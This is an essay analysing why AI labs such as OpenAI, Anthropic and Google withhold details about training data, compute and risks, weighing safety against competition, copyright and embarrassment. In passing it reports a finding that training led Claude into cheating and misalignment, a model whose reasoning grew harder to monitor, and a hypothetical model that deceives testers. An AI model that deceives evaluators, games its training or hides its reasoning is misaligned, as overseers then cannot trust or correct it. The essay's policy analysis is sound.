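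Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) argues that scores mainly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures. IBM, which scored 95, shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM spent about $10 million on the 8-billion-parameter Granite model whose costs it published. A model that small and cheap is neither very dangerous nor very valuable to copy, so IBM's example is weak evidence of how much full disclosure would harm OpenAI.

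### Disclosure about risks and about training

The scores on particular subjects are more informative than the totals. The table gives the share of indicators that each company met in 2025.

| Company | Properties of the training data | Compute | Risks | Measures to reduce risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
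| DeepSeek | 20% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 20% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Each subject has only five to nine indicators, so a single disclosure can change a score by 20 points. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI clearly publish selectively. They earned no points on compute but met most of the indicators on risk. If secrecy were their only aim, their scores would look more like xAI's. OpenAI was also selective about GPT-4's training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) records that the company explained how it used classifiers and a word list to filter out erotic text, but did not give the size of the dataset.

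Safety therefore helps explain what these two labs publish, but it explains less of what the industry leaves out. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. None disclosed how much of its training data overlapped with its test questions. That figure would help customers judge whether a model's scores were inflated and would be of little use to anyone trying to copy the model.

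According to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, the most capable models are now the least transparent. Developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without training code and made the code open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

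A safety-minded lab would be most secretive about its most capable models, but so would a lab that feared competitors, because those models are also the most valuable to copy. This pattern of secrecy is therefore poor evidence for either motive.

### The reasons companies gave

When Anthropic withheld information in 2025, it usually said the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave this answer for 27 of the 100 indicators. In its 2023 document, Anthropic had said it withheld capabilities research to avoid speeding up AI progress. Both reasons can be true, and some of the 27 indicators may be unrelated to capability methods. But if Anthropic saw withholding this information mainly as a safety measure, it would probably have mentioned safety.

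Google gave more specific reasons, saying that disclosing its data sources could help people poison the data by planting harmful text where the company would collect it. This is a real safety concern, but it doesn't explain why Google also withheld the size of the dataset. Google said that disclosing its compute could give competitors an idea of its approach if they combined the figure with details of the architecture and data, and could also help people find security weaknesses.

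Google is right that such figures reveal more together. OpenAI's calculation for GPT-3 comes to six operations per parameter for each training token. If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are correct, its training took 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations on 13 trillion tokens, which by the same ratio means that about 276 billion parameters were used for each token. The leaked total was 1.8 trillion, so a rival could infer that only about 15% of the network was active for each token. This is a good reason to withhold one of the three numbers but a weaker reason to withhold all of them, especially since Epoch AI can often estimate training compute from outside.

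Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described the measures they take to stop people stealing their models. Careless disclosure on this subject could help an attacker, but Anthropic and Google still published useful information about it. Fear of misuse is therefore not always a good reason to disclose nothing.

### Explanations besides safety and competition

Copyright is the obvious alternative to safety as an explanation for secrecy about training data. Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over its use of copyrighted work, for $1.5 billion. A published list of sources would give other copyright holders evidence, and Wan and colleagues think the litigation discourages disclosure. Companies met only 15% of the indicators on the properties of their training data, the lowest share for any subject. Privacy may also matter. OpenAI said only that GPT-4's sources "may include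 publicly available personal information", and a detailed breakdown could invite complaints.

According to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the complete data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The developers are very unlikely to have withheld the recipe for fear of misuse, since they let anyone download their models. They may have withheld it because of copyright, or because a rival could use it to train a better model. A Swiss public consortium, which had less reason to worry about competitors, released its data and training code along with its weights.

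Labs withhold some information that would not help a rival because it could embarrass them or expose them to legal liability. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing risks could make lawsuits more likely. OpenAI said that the people who labelled GPT-4's data received a market wage, but did not publish the wage or say where they worked. A competitor would learn almost nothing about training from either fact, but a low wage could bring bad press.

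Product timing delays publication rather than preventing it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that a six-page card followed three weeks later and a longer report in June. Sixty British lawmakers signed a letter saying that Google had broken a promise it made at an international summit. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Most likely, the product was ready before the documentation, since a company that wanted to hide the results would not have published them that summer. OpenAI, by contrast, gave a safety argument for refusing to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that the model was not at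 the frontier.

Securities law may explain some of Anthropic's silence around its share sale in November 2026, but it cannot explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details in 2023, when OpenAI had no listed shares.

### Six things labs commonly withhold

| Item | Would disclosure help followers? | Motive that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A little, mainly in combination with other figures | Competition |
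| Data sources | Yes, especially with the filters and mixture | Copyright and competition; safety to a small extent, because of poisoning |
| Architecture | Yes, if the design is new | Competition and safety about equally |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Yes, because they provide training tasks and show where a lab expects progress | Competition; safety gives reasons both to withhold and to disclose |
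| Unfavourable comparisons with rivals | No | Embarrassment |
| Vulnerabilities in a rival's model | Hardly, though attackers could use them | Safety for a short delay; fear of retaliation for a long one |

Architecture is the hardest item for which to judge whether safety explains the secrecy. Anthropic refused to show its architecture even to METR's embedded staff. Safety could be the reason, because a leak could speed up a careless developer. But a lab that cared only about safety would also want evaluators to check for designs that hide a model's reasoning.

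Safety is also a reason both to withhold reinforcement learning environments and to share them. A rival could train on a lab's tasks, but outside researchers may need them to explain a result like Anthropic's on cheating and misalignment. Sharing the tasks privately with those researchers would address both concerns better than keeping the tasks secret.

Safety is a poor explanation for suppressing unfavourable comparisons, like those reportedly blocked at DeepMind, because publishing them would not help anyone build a dangerous system.

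### Does the motive matter?

The labs' best reply is that a mixed motive does not make the safety effect any smaller. A drug company that tests its medicines thoroughly because it fears lawsuits still protects its patients. This reply is convincing for capability methods, provided that withholding them delays careless developers and somebody uses the time well. It does not justify secrecy about wages, test overlap or bad comparisons, because that secrecy slows nobody down.

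Critics can answer that a lab's motive predicts which details it will withhold next. Suppose that two labs have published exactly the same things, and each discovers that its new model deceives testers more often than the last one. Fixing the problem would delay the launch by two months. A lab that cares mainly about safety would publish the result to warn others, while one that cares mainly about revenue would be tempted to call it a trade secret. Nobody could have known which lab to trust from their identical publication records.

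Critics are right that a lab's past publications offer little reassurance if publishing them did the lab little harm. Labs have sometimes published findings that made them look bad. Anthropic reported that its own training could make Claude misaligned, and OpenAI admitted that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. But Anthropic also removed from its August 2026 risk report the admission that AI might already have doubled its pace of progress.

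The motive also affects which remedy would work. If labs withhold a figure because they fear giving rivals an advantage, requiring every lab to publish it at the same time would remove much of the disadvantage. Google's complaint that there is no standard way to report environmental effects suggests that it might accept such a rule for energy and carbon. If labs withhold a method because it is dangerous, the same rule would spread it, so they should show it to a regulator in confidence instead.
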